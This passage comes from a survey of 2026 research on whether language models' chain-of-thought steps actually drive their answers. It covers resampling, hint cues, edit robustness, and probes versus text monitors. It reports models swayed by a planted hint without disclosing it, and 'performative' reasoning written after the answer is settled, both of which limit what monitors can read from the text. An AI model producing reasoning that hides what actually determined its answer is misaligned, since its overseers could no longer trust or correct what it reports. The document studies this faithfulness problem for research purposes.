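$V(s)$ is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability after adding step $a$. In the baker's problem, the advantage of step 3 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Unlike the measure in *Thought Anchors*, the advantage shows whether a step made the original answer more or less likely.

Du and colleagues collected solutions to 180 mathematics problems from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and ran 50 continuations from every step. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95 percent confident that it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. When the smallest model answered without its long reasoning mode, about 2 percent of its steps were consequential. In one geometry solution, two sentences suggested that the model might have made an error.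 The first had no effect, but the other uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 percent.

They then asked judges with up to 32 billion parameters to rate each step from the text alone, and trained versions of the same models, called critics, to predict the steps' effects. Because 50 continuations give only an estimate of each effect, even a judge given the true effects could not get a perfect score. The table shows the critics' scores, measured by the area under a precision-recall curve, alongside estimates of the highest achievable score. The test problems came from the same datasets as the training problems.

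| Solutions | Trained critics | Highest achievable |
|---|---|---|
| Ending in a correct answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 0.28–0.30 | About 0.6 |

The best untrained judge scored only a ninth of the achievable level. Critics did better on solutions with wrong answers, partly because the consequential step in those solutions was often the one that stated the answer, which is easy to spot. In correct solutions, even the critics' most confident choices were usually wrong.

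Du and colleagues found that the steps language-model judges picked as important were a poor guide to which steps affected the output. This resembles the ERASER result, in which agreement with human annotators did not show that a rationale was faithful. The comparison is limited because the judges were models rather than people and the solutions came from small models. A stronger judge might identify the influential steps somewhat more accurately.

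A judge can't fully determine a step's advantage from the text, because it depends on what the model would otherwise have written. If a model would calculate 4 × 12 correctly in every run, the calculation has an advantage of zero even though the solution needs it. A judge who marks it as important is reasonably assessing its role in the solution, not how it changed the outcome.

### What a planted cue does to the steps

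Du and colleagues also looked for consequential steps in a version of the hint test. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, with its long reasoning mode on, judged 100 everyday moral conflicts in which most people had thought the person describing the conflict was in the wrong. Adding a cue that suggested the opposite verdict raised the model's agreement with that verdict from 37 to 95 percent. The share of responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58 to 15 percent. In one response with the cue, the final answer was almost certain from the start, so no step could make it much more likely. A model can therefore disclose a cue and still write reasoning in which no step affects the answer.

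Macar and colleagues found that a hint can also change a model's answer by changing its reasoning. They selected 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, a professor's opinion, had swayed the model without the model mentioning it. They then copied the resulting reasoning, sentence by sentence, into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30 percent less often.

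These results are compatible, though they come from different models and tasks. While the cue is in the prompt, it can make the outcome nearly certain before the reasoning begins. Once researchers remove the cue, any remaining influence has to come from the reasoning text, where it is spread over many slightly biased steps, so looking for one decisive sentence would miss it.

### Robustness to edits

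*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested edits to the reasoning of nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers interrupted correct solutions in mathematics, science and logic at five points between 10 and 90 percent of the way through. Some edits were harmless, such as a paraphrase of the reasoning so far or a correct step from another model. Others inserted random characters, a passage from Wikipedia, a wrong step, a false fact or the opening of an unrelated argument. The model then continued eight times, and it counted as robust on a problem if at least five continuations reached the correct answer.

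Most models were robust to edits in their reasoning on nearly every problem. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often. In one case, a passage about slavery interrupted a problem about a two-digit number. The model wrote that the passage was irrelevant and returned to the problem.

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, even though it left the meaning intact. Normally about 15 percent of sentences expressed doubt. That share rose after most edits but fell to about 8 percent after a paraphrase, apparently because the rewriting had removed phrases such as "let me check" and the model continued in the more confident style. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, but their chains were much shorter and may have contained little self-checking for a paraphrase to remove. Adding "Wait"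 after an edit usually helped slightly on the logic problems. The largest gain in robustness, 20.5 percentage points, came after an unrelated argument was inserted near the beginning.

Recovery also made the reasoning longer. The table shows the average percentage change in length for four of the models.

| Model | Paraphrase | Wrong step | Wikipedia passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −37 | +32 | +665 |
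| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −62 | +10 | +54 |
| QwQ-32B | −44 | +16 | +167 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | +331 | +390 | +625 |

Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step from another model, so the interruption itself probably caused most of its increase. Averages over all the models therefore overstate how much extra text models write to recover from errors.

The choice of problems also favored robustness. The experiment used only problems that every model could solve, including the one with 1.5 billion parameters, so they were easy for the larger models. When QwQ-32B continued edited reasoning from the smallest model, it was robust on 97.1 percent of problems. The smallest model was robust on 67.1 percent when it continued QwQ-32B's reasoning and 65.3 percent when it continued its own. Recovery thus depends mainly on the model that continues the reasoning, but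 that model could be repairing the text or solving the problem without it.

### Ignored reasoning or successful repair

Suppose we edit the reasoning for the baker's problem so that it begins "4 × 12 = 46". A model might continue "48 − 15 = 33" without comment, or it might first write "Wait, 4 × 12 is 48". The answer is the same either way, but only the comment shows that the edited line affected what the model wrote.

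In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tried to separate these cases. They changed one step in correct solutions by Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, removed everything after it and let the model continue. Another language model then classified the continuations. Figures in the table are percentages.

| Questions | Accuracy before edits | Passed over silently | Corrected openly | Followed to a wrong answer |
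|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (exams) | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BBH (harder reasoning) | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The model followed errors more often on harder questions. Changing numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5 percent of cases on a harder arithmetic task, so the kind of edit doesn't explain this pattern. The effect of difficulty agrees with Xin's box-swapping experiment, in which models relied on the written steps they needed. A model trained to imitate R1 followed errors less often.

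The division between silent and open recovery is much less certain. When Jia and Mu gave the classifying model four different sets of instructions, the share it labelled as silent ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 percent. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 97.4 percent of 500 cases, and they labelled many of the supposed corrections as silent.

Even perfect labels would describe only what the model wrote. A model could read "46", recalculate internally and write "48" without comment. Jia and Mu would count this as ignoring the step, even though the model had corrected the error. Their conclusion that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks is therefore only one interpretation of the 94.5 percent. If the answer stays the same after a true statement is replaced with a false one, the false statement did not determine the answer, but the true statement may still have influenced the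 original answer.

### Loss of influence late in the text

If models settle on an answer before they finish writing, late steps should matter less than early ones. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report a "reasoning horizon" at 70 to 85 percent of the chain, beyond which steps have little or even negative influence. They corrupt one step, remove all later ones and measure the margin $L$ by which the correct answer's score exceeds that of the best alternative:

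$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupt}}}{|L_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the normalized logit difference decay (NLDD) is 75. The horizon is the step with the highest average NLDD, excluding the first step. The table gives each reported horizon as a percentage of the chain.

| Task | Steps | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
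| School mathematics | 8 | 75 | 63 | 75 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 92 | 92 | 75 |
| Logical deduction | 16 | 100 | 100 | 69 |

Only three of the nine results fall between 70 and 85 percent. In two others, the most influential step was the last one, so there were no later steps to lose influence. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a step may score low because the model hardly relied on it or because the earlier steps were already sufficient. The chains were short, each task had 100 examples, and the models weren't built for long reasoning, so the 70 to 85 percent range is a poor rule for frontier models.

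Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied longer texts from three open reasoning models. They made the model answer after every sentence and looked for the largest single rise in confidence. They excluded questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. The point at which the answer settled depended heavily on the model. Gemma 4 26B often settled after 13 to 23 percent of the text, while gpt-oss-20b took 43 to 68 percent. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) also tracks changes in a model's answer and the text it writes after its last decision.

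On competition mathematics, Scalena and colleagues also altered 20 percent of the numbers in parts of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. The answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs when the changes came before the point of commitment and in 95 percent when they came after it. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the late changes left an intact solution earlier in the text, whereas the early changes left the model with only the altered part. When the researchers altered half of the late numbers, 28 percent of answers changed, so the later text still had some influence.

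They also located the point of commitment with hindsight. If a late check had found a real mistake, the answer would have changed and the point of commitment would probably have moved. Many of the later checks may have had no influence because there was nothing to correct.

### Early commitment and difficulty

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for commitment inside much larger open models, DeepSeek R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its internal activations. They compared the probe with forced answers and with a monitor, another language model that read the reasoning so far and reported whether it pointed to an answer.

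On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the beginning, long before the monitor could. On the harder GPQA questions, all three started near chance and improved more gradually. The researchers compared how fast the probe and the monitor improved. For R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA, which means that text and internal state advanced almost together on the harder questions. For GPT-OSS, the difference was 0.435 on MMLU and still a substantial 0.227 on GPQA.

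On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90 percent before R1 began to reason, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe's top answer was at first one that was correct only for Python 2. It changed at about the point where R1's text reached the difference between the versions.

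Boppana and colleagues call reasoning of the first kind performative. The word may be too strong, because they told the monitor to abstain unless the text pointed to an answer. A model that reviews each option before concluding will therefore create a gap between the probe and the monitor, even if the review is a genuine check. Expressions of doubt and sudden realizations were less than half as common in texts where the probe stayed above 90 percent confidence, which suggests that many reflected real uncertainty. However, they did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

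The probe could detect the final answer earlier in R1's reasoning than in the reasoning of smaller models trained to imitate it. This supports the view that larger models depend less on their written reasoning, at least for questions that are easy for them. However, models with 7 to 32 billion parameters differed little. Stopping R1 when the probe reached 95 percent confidence cut its token use on MMLU by 68 percent and kept 97 percent of its accuracy.

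Resampling can't show in the same way that a model settles on its answer early. Du and colleagues measured the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards. Turning on long reasoning in the smallest Qwen3 model raised that share from 24 to 61 percent. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But each resampled continuation includes all the reasoning the model goes on to write, so a high probability at the start shows only that the model reliably reaches the answer, not that it already has it.

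Probes have a different weakness, because they can detect information that the model isn't using yet. Dalton found that a model's own preferred answer changed considerably as it reasoned about addition problems, and usually settled on the correct one only near the end. An answer that a probe reads early may therefore be a first guess that later steps could still change.
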